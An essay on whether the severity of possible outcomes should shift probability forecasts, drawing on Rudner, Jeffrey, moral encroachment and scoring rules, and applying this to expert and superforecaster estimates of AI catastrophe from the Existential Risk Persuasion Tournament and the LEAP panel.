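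Paying for accuracy may not remove every bias. Engelmann and colleagues found that larger rewards for correct answers reduced wishful thinking only when extra effort could make the pattern people were judging less ambiguous. *Deciphering the effects of incentive motivation on probabilistic judgments* reports four experiments in which offering money for accurate probability judgments biased those judgments. The bias was larger for people's confidence in their own decisions than for their beliefs about outside events.

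### Rudner and Jeffrey

Even if severity does change beliefs, that might be a mistake. The best-known argument for giving stakes a place in science comes from Richard Rudner's 1953 paper *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. It has four premises:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work.
2. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore judge that the evidence is strong enough.
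4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

Scientists must therefore make value judgments as part of their work. Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. We should demand much stronger evidence about the drug, because a mistake could kill someone.

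Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956, in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, by denying the first premise. Jeffrey thought scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave other people to act on them. A single hypothesis bears on many decisions, and a mistake does more harm in some than in others. For example, giving a vaccine to children requires more certainty that it contains no live polio virus than giving it to animals does. A scientist who accepted the hypothesis that the vaccine is free of live virus would have to choose one standard for both uses. Stating a probability avoids this, just as a 5% forecast can serve hospitals with different action thresholds.

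Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who settles on a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%. That hypothesis could be wrong too, so the scientist still has to decide whether the evidence for it is strong enough, given how serious a mistake would be.

The answer to Rudner depends on what "settling on a probability" means. If it means having a credence, it need not involve accepting any further claim. An analyst can be 5% confident of an incident without first reaching a verdict on the sentence "my confidence is 5%". If every credence required such a verdict, that verdict would need its own standard of evidence, and the regress would never end.

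Rudner has a better case if settling on a probability means publishing it, because the analyst has to decide when the work is good enough to publish, and the stakes are relevant to that decision. But high stakes are a reason to keep working, not to replace 5% with 20%. A forecast can do harm by being too high as well as too low, and an analyst who knows which way the current figure is likely to be wrong should already have corrected it.

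Later defenders of Rudner have looked for value judgments at earlier stages of research. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas discussed experiments on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous, so any probability of cancer calculated from the slides depends on how the pathologists classified them.

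Jeffrey's approach could also apply to the slides. If ten slides each have a 40% chance of showing a tumour, the expected number with tumours is four. A pathologist who counts all ten for safety, or none to avoid a false alarm, discards the uncertainty that Jeffrey wanted scientists to report. The calculation should use the 40% at every step.

This is easier with ten slides than with a large computer model. In *Values and Uncertainties in the Predictions of Global Climate Models* (2012), Eric Winsberg argued that a climate model's development involves too many choices for anyone to identify and correct for them all. Modellers have worked harder on some quantities partly because people cared more about them. This seems to be the strongest version of Rudner's point. It shows that values can influence an honest credence, but not that a forecaster who notices such an influence should welcome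 it or add another.

Gregor Betz defended Jeffrey's side in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013). He argued that scientists can weaken a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt, for example by giving a wide range instead of a single figure. Katie Steele's *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012) had raised a practical difficulty. Advisers often have to fit their beliefs into a few standard categories, and when none fits exactly, they must decide which misfit is worse. The weather forecasters with their four likelihood categories face this problem, but it is much smaller for an analyst who can report any percentage.

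### Whether stakes can make a credence unjustified

Another dispute is about whether stakes affect what a person knows. Suppose a man thinks his bank is open on Saturday because he went there on a Saturday two weeks ago. If little depends on it, people may say he knows. If he will lose his house unless he deposits a cheque by Monday, they may say he should make sure. Jason Stanley argued in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005) that whether someone knows a fact can depend on what is at stake for them. Philosophers call this view pragmatic encroachment.

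Experiments have found some evidence that stakes affect how people talk about knowledge. Francis, Beaman and Hansen (2019) found that participants were readier to say that a person could know something without checking when the stakes were lower.

Such cases do not show that credences should change. The man can remain 95% confident that the bank is open while no longer treating the matter as settled. Brian Weatherson proposed in *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?* (2005) that stakes affect whether a person's credence is high enough to count as a belief, but do not change the credence. Similarly, a larger preventable loss lowers the hospital group's action threshold without changing its credence.

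Sarah Moss made a stronger claim in *Moral Encroachment* (2018), arguing that moral considerations can affect whether probabilistic beliefs are justified, and not only outright beliefs. Many examples in this literature involve judging a person by group statistics. A visitor to a company might think that a woman in the corridor is probably an assistant because most women there are. The visitor's credence may match the statistics, but if the woman is a director, the judgment wrongs her, and the visitor arguably needed better evidence before forming it.

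On this argument, the analyst's credence needs more support to be justified when an error would do more harm. An error about a severe incident would do great harm, so a credence of 5% might be justified for a light shower but not for a severe incident, even with evidence of the same quality.

Even if high stakes raise the standard for a justified credence, they give the analyst no reason to raise the credence itself to 20%, because a credence of 20% would need at least as much support and overestimates do harm too. The analyst might reasonably look for more evidence, or hold an imprecise credence in the meantime.

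The best objection to letting stakes raise the credence is that decision-makers already count the harm separately when they use the credence. Suppose the hospital group buys insurance that would halve its losses from an incident. If its credence depended on its losses, buying the policy would make it less confident that an incident would happen, even though it had learned nothing about AI systems. Two groups with the same evidence but different losses would also disagree about the chance of the same incident, and sharing evidence could not resolve their disagreement.

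Raising the probability of whatever would be terrible to overlook can also be impossible when a mistake in either direction is harmful. Suppose a new antibiotic is equally likely to be toxic or safe, and patients will die if doctors use a toxic drug or withhold a safe one. Someone following this rule would have to raise both probabilities above 50%, which can't be done. A doctor who keeps both at 50% can weigh the two harms when deciding whether to use the drug.

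A defender of moral encroachment can reply to these objections that a credence is not just an input to decisions, because a credence about a person may wrong that person even if nobody acts on it. Ethicists disagree about this, but the dispute has little bearing on the analyst, whose forecast is not a judgment of anyone's character or status.

### Attitudes to error in the starting probability

Evidence changes a probability that a person already has, so it cannot by itself determine the starting probability, known as a prior. Some philosophers think a person can reasonably choose a prior partly on the basis of their attitude to error. The idea goes back to William James, who wrote in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that believing truths and avoiding errors are separate aims and that people can weigh them differently.

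Richard Pettigrew turned James's idea into a mathematical theory, first in *Jamesian Epistemology Formalised* (2016) and then in the book *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2022). In a simple version, a person with no evidence compares credences by their best and worst possible accuracy, giving the best case a weight w and the worst case a weight 1 − w. With the Brier score as the measure of inaccuracy, a credence r below 50% has a penalty of r² at best and (1 − r)² at worst, so the person minimizes

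w r² + (1 − w)(1 − r)²

If w is above one half, this is lowest at r = 1 − w. Someone who gives the best case a weight of 0.8 can therefore start at 20%, or equally well at 80%, since the two outcomes are treated alike. Anyone who gives the worst case at least half the weight starts at 50%.

These attitudes can make a large difference to later credences. Suppose the analyst finds evidence that is 19 times as likely if there will be no incident as if there will be one. A prior of 50% falls to 5%, a prior of 20% falls to 1.3%, and a prior of 80% falls to 17.4%. If Pettigrew is right, people with the same evidence can therefore reasonably disagree. But on this theory, how terrible an incident would be is no reason to choose a prior of 80% over 20%, because the choice depends only on how accurate the credence might turn out to be.

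Boris Babic's *A Theory of Epistemic Risk* (2019) allows a person to mind one kind of error more than the other. Babic shows that a credence's risk falls as its expected inaccuracy rises, so the least risky credence has the highest expected penalty. On the graph of a proper score, this is the top of the dome, where the penalty is the same whether or not the event happens. For the Brier score it is 50%. For the lopsided score with weight 1/c, the penalty is r − 1 − ln r if the event happens and r if it doesn't. These are equal when ln r = −1, so the least risky credence is about 37%.

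That result arises because the score gives most of its weight to users with low action thresholds, and the difference between a low probability and a very low one matters most to them. It may be surprising, because one might expect a person who worries about misses to start above 50%.

Levinstein proposes basing a score's weights on the decisions that lie ahead. Practical stakes could then affect a prior, because they would determine the score, which would determine the starting probability. A hospital group with a single decision to make would start at its action threshold, because the expected cost of a wrong decision is highest there. If the group's preventable loss rose from $10 million to $100 million, its starting probability would fall from 10% to 1%, whereas a safety margin would raise it.

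If these theories are right, evidence alone does not determine a rational credence, and a person's values about error may legitimately affect it. Their effect can be substantial when there is little evidence. But a person chooses the prior once, before seeing the evidence, and then changes it only in response to evidence. Learning that an incident would be more severe than expected is not a reason to choose a new prior.

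Repeated observations also reduce the influence of the prior. Suppose one analyst starts with a prior of 50%, equivalent to having seen one incident in two years, and another starts with 5%, equivalent to one incident in twenty years. After a century with five incidents, the first analyst's forecast is 6/102, or 5.9%, and the second's is 6/120, or 5.0%. For events that have never happened, there is no such record to bring the two forecasts closer.

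### Stakes and the search for evidence

The two sides largely agree that high stakes can justify looking for more evidence. I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that a person who maximizes expected value never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding, and expects to do better if it might change the decision. Evidence that costs money is worth buying only if its value exceeds its price.

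The hospital group has a credence of 5% and can take a $1 million precaution to prevent a $10 million loss. An audit has a 25% chance of raising the credence to 14% and a 75% chance of lowering it to 2%. Without the audit, the group would not take the precaution. If the audit raises the credence to 14%, the group takes the precaution and saves an expected $0.4 million. The audit is therefore worth a quarter of that, or $100,000. If the precaution and the loss were both ten times as large, the same audit would be worth $1 million.

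Higher stakes do not always make a given audit more valuable. If the preventable loss rises to $100 million and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to 1%. The group will then take the precaution whether the forecast is 14%, 5% or 2%, so the audit is worth nothing. An audit equally likely to produce 0.5% or 9.5% would be worth $250,000, because the group would skip the precaution at 0.5%.

Neither audit raises or lowers the credence on average. For any piece of evidence E that might or might not turn up,

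P(incident) = P(E) × P(incident | E) + P(not E) × P(incident | not E)

In the first audit, the average credence after the result is 0.25 × 14% + 0.75 × 2% = 5%, the same as the group's starting credence. An analyst who expected the evidence to raise the credence on average should have had a higher credence already. This audit is three times as likely to lower the credence as to raise it, but the rise would be 9 percentage points and the fall only 3.

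An analyst who wants a high probability cannot guarantee one by investigating until it appears. If the analyst starts at 5% and updates correctly, the chance of ever reaching 20% is at most 25%, however long the search and whatever the rule for stopping. If the chance were higher, the average credence across possible outcomes would end up above 5%.

Stakes can still bias an investigation if the analyst treats alarming and reassuring results differently. Suppose the analyst accepts the audit when it points to 14% but, because so much is at stake, dismisses it as inconclusive and stays at 5% when it points to 2%. The average credence after the audit is then 0.25 × 14% + 0.75 × 5%, or 7.25%. The analyst may sincerely believe the result, and every step may feel like ordinary care. The analyst could remove this bias, without being any less careful, by deciding before the audit how much to check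 each result.

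## AI risk estimates that cannot be scored

The analyst's institute can score a forecast of an incident this year by checking the news in January. But if a forecast of human extinction by 2100 comes true, nobody will be left to score it. If it doesn't, the institute will have to wait until 2100 to score it, and the forecaster will probably have died by then.

Suppose a forecaster believes extinction has a 3% chance and expects to receive a Brier penalty only if people survive. If the forecaster reports a probability r, the expected penalty is 0.97 × r², which is lowest when r is zero. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the infinite logarithmic penalty for reporting zero if extinction occurs would push forecasters towards the higher end of their range, but no one would be left to impose it. A forecaster who took such a score seriously would therefore lower the reported probability rather than raise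 it.

In practice, a score that arrives decades from now hardly matters to a forecaster. Someone who values a payment 10% less for each year of waiting would today value $100 paid in 2100 at about 4 cents. If a forecaster gives an ordinary Brier score any positive weight, the honest report is best, but if the weight is zero, every report does equally well. In both cases, the harm from extinction is the same whatever the forecaster reports, so its severity is no reason to report 10% or 1% instead of 3%.

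However, a very small private motive can now change what a forecaster reports. Reporting 10% instead of an honest 3% adds 0.0049k to the expected penalty. When k is 0.0004, that is about 0.000002, which a mild wish to agree with one's colleagues would outweigh. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call the subject "an extreme-stakes domain with slow accuracy feedback", and it is the slow feedback that removes the incentive to be honest.

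### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to get careful estimates anyway was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either specialists in threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, or "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-range questions about geopolitics and economics. Hadshar, in an account written with the institute, gives their median forecasts for AI:

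| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Over 10% of people die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The institute counted a fall below 5,000 people as extinction. The experts' median was 3%, but they disagreed widely. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a quarter of them gave 0.25% or less and a quarter gave 12% or more, so their average was at least 3.8%. A reader who thinks each expert equally likely to be right should use the average, for the same reason that an analyst who finds two probabilities equally plausible should report their mean.

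The tournament's organisers knew that they could not pay anyone for correctly forecasting extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* raises the worry that people used to prediction markets might therefore give extinction too low a probability, since they could never collect on that bet. It points out that most of the prize money rewarded other things, such as persuading other participants, forecasting smaller events like a limited nuclear exchange, and predicting other people's forecasts.

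For questions about the years after 2030, participants gave their own probability and also predicted the answers of the other experts and superforecasters. According to Hadshar, the reward depended on how accurate those predictions of others were. The 3% and 0.38% are therefore medians of probabilities that nobody scored. An expert who believed 1% could have written 10% without reducing their reward.

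Many participants separated the probability of a disaster from the case for preventing it. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, at 4% against 2.13%. Yet when the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce such risks, both they and the experts gave AI the largest share. They may have thought that work on AI risk was underfunded.

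### Predicting other people's forecasts

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed rewarding people for predicting each other's forecasts. They wanted to score forecasts on questions whose answers cannot be checked, such as how many lives a mask mandate would have saved. The organiser divides forecasters with strong records into two groups that work separately, and pays each person according to how close they come to the other group's median. If a forecaster reports r, the other group's median is m, and the penalty is (r − m)², the forecaster does best by reporting their expected value of m. The organiser knows m as soon as the tournament closes, and so can score forecasts about 2100 without waiting until then.

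Such a scheme may not produce good forecasts of the world. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Once they settle on any of these, nobody gains by changing alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, they can match her only by doing it too.

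The researchers also give a model in which forecasters care about the truth for its own sake, with strength α, and about the prize, with strength π. The best report is

(α × own estimate of the truth + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π)

If everyone's evidence is equally unbiased, a forecaster's own estimate is also their best guess of the others' average, so both parts lead them to report that estimate.

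The formula also applies when forecasters expect each other to exaggerate. Suppose everyone expects the others to add four percentage points for safety, and the prize matters three times as much as the truth. The best response is to add three points. Anyone who foresees that response should add only 2.25, and with further rounds of this reasoning the exaggeration shrinks to zero. If forecasters care only about the prize, though, the best response to four added points is to add four. The exaggeration can then persist indefinitely, and reciprocal scoring cannot expose it because everyone shares and expects the same bias.

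Karger and colleagues discuss four ways the method can fail. Forecasters may expect their colleagues to be biased, may ignore information they think the others lack, may be lazy, or may collude with a friend in the other group. Large teams reduce the second problem. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Recruiting forecasters known to be accurate would address expected bias, but nobody has a record of accuracy on extinction. Under this method, an AI researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 20% and expects the superforecasters to say 0.4% should predict 0.4%.

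The method did well in an experiment on ordinary questions. The researchers asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group could win the same prizes in a random draw. Relative to the control group's average error, the median error was 0.53 standard deviations lower with prizes for accuracy, 0.52 lower with prizes for matching the panel, and 0.34 lower in the control group. The control group's median was below its own average because a few people made very large errors. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, prizes for accuracy did slightly better than prizes for matching, by 0.61 to 0.51.

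Those questions all had answers within a month, and the panel could look up last week's COVID-19 cases, so anyone trying to match the panel had good reason to study the facts. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this holds for forecasts of extinction, because more effort may not bring a forecaster closer to the truth when there is so little evidence. They add that the published medians are now an obvious starting point. If participants in a new tournament all started from 3% and 0.38%, they might agree more closely without having learned anything about AI.

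In the 2022 tournament, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth of these predictors in each group, the median chance of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. This doesn't show that the experts' 3% estimate was inflated. Hadshar explains that the superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may just know what their friends think. The top fifth of AI experts was also only five people.

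### Why the groups disagreed

The experts' median for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. Both groups were forecasting the same event, so its severity can explain the gap only if it affected the experts more. That may have happened, since the gap in the forecasts for 2050 was wider for the worse outcome. The experts' figure was 7 times the superforecasters' for the deaths of 10% of people and 37 times for extinction. But the same pattern would appear if the experts honestly thought that an AI able to kill a tenth of humanity would probably be able to kill the rest.

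The size of the gap does not settle the question either. In the orchard experiments, poison raised people's estimates by three to five percentage points, and the gap between 0.38% and 3% is only 2.6 points. Nobody knows whether severity has an effect that large when probabilities are this low, or when the forecasters are specialists who have thought about a question for months.

In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters and experts estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% without this assumption to 1% with it, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. If the risk without AGI is negligible, these figures imply that the superforecasters gave AGI about a 22.5% chance of arriving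 by 2070 and the experts about 33%. The experts' estimate is then about 1.5 times the superforecasters' for the arrival of AGI, but 6 times theirs for extinction once it arrives. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be about what AGI would do, though this division is rough because medians do not combine exactly.

There are several explanations that don't involve anyone shading a forecast because the stakes are high:

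- **Selection.** People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to make a career of it, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out. Each expert could then report an honest credence, and the median would still be higher than that of equally informed people who chose other careers. They suspect a milder version among forecasters, whose community overlaps with groups worried about extinction.
- **Evidence.** The experts may know relevant facts about AI, or the superforecasters may be better at weighing them. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, barely moved either side. If the gap came mainly from facts that one side lacked, it should have narrowed.
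- **Worldview.** For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked together on the question. The concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, many of the disagreements came from fundamental differences in outlook that go beyond AI.
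- **Signalling.** A high number can show commitment to the cause of AI safety. A low one can make a professor or a superforecaster look level-headed.

Selection and worldview seem the most likely explanations, because they account for why the groups differed from the start and why discussion changed so little. Like the analyst's safety margin, signalling produces dishonest reports, but the forecaster is concerned with their own reputation rather than the victims. Some forecasters may have inflated their estimates because the stakes were high, but the tournament provides no good evidence that they did.

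Narayanan and Kapoor mention reasons forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but set them aside, arguing that people who want to restrict AI must justify their numbers. That may be a sensible rule for governments, but it does not show that the numbers are too high.

Defenders of such forecasts reply that sceptics also rely on estimates when they call a risk "negligible", and that a number at least lets other people see what they mean. Numbers can also be checked for consistency. Suppose a sceptic puts extinction at one in a million, gives a severe incident this year a 5% chance, and admits that an incident would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. The last two numbers imply an extinction risk of at least 5% of one in a thousand, or one in 20,000, so the sceptic has to change one of the three numbers. This check can be done without waiting until 2100, but it doesn't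 show which number is wrong.

### Forecasts that have come due

Another reply is that people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress deserve less trust when they dismiss its dangers. Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be used to look for a link between underestimating AI progress and dismissing its dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions have known answers, and that both groups expected too little progress in AI. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Across that question and three other tests of AI, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

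Across all subjects, however, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The specialists were further off on clean energy, for example. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which fits the idea that people join a field because they think it will go far. Fear can hardly explain the specialists' optimism about hydrogen, since cheap hydrogen is not a disaster.

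The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their long-term risk estimates, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried about extinction as the less accurate ones.

Later records mostly show that forecasters underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's own March 2025 article also underestimated the pace, even though its figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 assumed that existing trends would continue.

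Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The only large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

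Most forecasters predicted too little AI progress. This is a good reason to raise forecasts of AI capabilities, especially those from people who have underestimated progress several times. It also counts against the idea that forecasters habitually exaggerate everything alarming about AI, because someone who thought fast progress was dangerous and added a safety margin would have predicted too much.

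But a forecast of catastrophe also depends on how dangerous capable AI would be, and the benchmark results do not test that. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance and catastrophe a 10% chance if it arrives, for a total of 2%. If the right figures were 80% and 1%, the right total would be 0.8%. The forecaster would have badly underestimated progress and still overestimated the risk. According to the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median would rise to only 1%, half the experts' original 2%, if they became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070.

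Waiting for the tournament's 2030 deadline will not help much in judging which group's estimate was better. The superforecasters gave AI extinction by then a 0.0001% chance and the experts gave it 0.02%, so survival is only 1.0002 times as likely under the superforecasters' estimate as under the experts'.

### Reading one published number

The newest large source of AI forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, also from the institute, reports that in the ninth survey, from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. This could easily become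 the headline "Experts see 10% chance of AI catastrophe".

The 10% is the experts' median estimate if AI progress is rapid, meaning that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. If progress is slow, the median is 2%. About half of the experts gave 10% or more, so the figure isn't an upper bound. The institute asked how likely the catastrophe was, not what governments should prepare for, so the figure isn't a planning assumption either. As a median, it may not match the average of the experts' stated probabilities or any one expert's full opinion.

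The two scenarios also do not show how much danger faster progress would add. Karger and colleagues warn about this, using masks as an example. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives might still predict more COVID-19 deaths if the government requires masks, because governments are more likely to require them when a pandemic is severe. Similarly, part of the rise from 2% to 10% may reflect some experts' belief that rapid progress would come with weak regulation.

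To get an overall probability, a reader needs the chance of rapid progress, but an earlier survey of the panel did not ask for it directly. It asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. The institute first reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030. The blogger titotal explained the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it otherwise. The expert's best answer under squared error is then 36%. With the same expectations about the panel, an answer of 23% would imply a credence of only about 4%.

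The institute corrected its wording but defended the question. It argued that people may never agree on whether progress was rapid, whereas it can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. But when a scorable question replaces an unscorable one, the answer may not reveal the belief that readers care about. The institute could ask both questions, as titotal suggests.

Panellists may also have something to gain from reporting a high or a low number. Some work on AI policy, where a high estimate may attract money and attention. Others work for AI companies, which might face restrictions if officials took the risk seriously. One person can do little to move the median, though. Someone who already believes 15% cannot move it by reporting 50%, and someone who believes 5% can move it by at most about one place in the ranking. If half the panel skewed their answers in the same direction, the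 median could move a lot. In the first three surveys, economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy experts differed significantly in only 32 of 408 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce. This suggests that professional interests did not much affect their forecasts of progress, but those comparisons did not cover the risk of catastrophe.

The same people also answered questions that someone can score. In the ninth survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The superforecasters gave it 70%, so the experts were not the more alarmed group about this smaller harm. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2025, and the experts forecast $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress was slow and $31 billion if it was rapid.

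If the panel's forecasts of harm turn out too high but its forecasts of harmless developments do not, that will be some evidence of shading and a reason to discount the 10%. If both turn out too high, the experts probably just expect too much from AI. Distinguishing these two explanations would require results from several surveys, because one big cyberattack could affect many answers at once.

Until then, readers can treat the two medians as honest but uncertain estimates and apply their own action thresholds. An official with a threshold of 1% should take the precaution at either 2% or 10%. An official with a threshold of 5% has to judge how likely rapid progress is. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, that official should act when the chance of rapid progress is above 37.5%.
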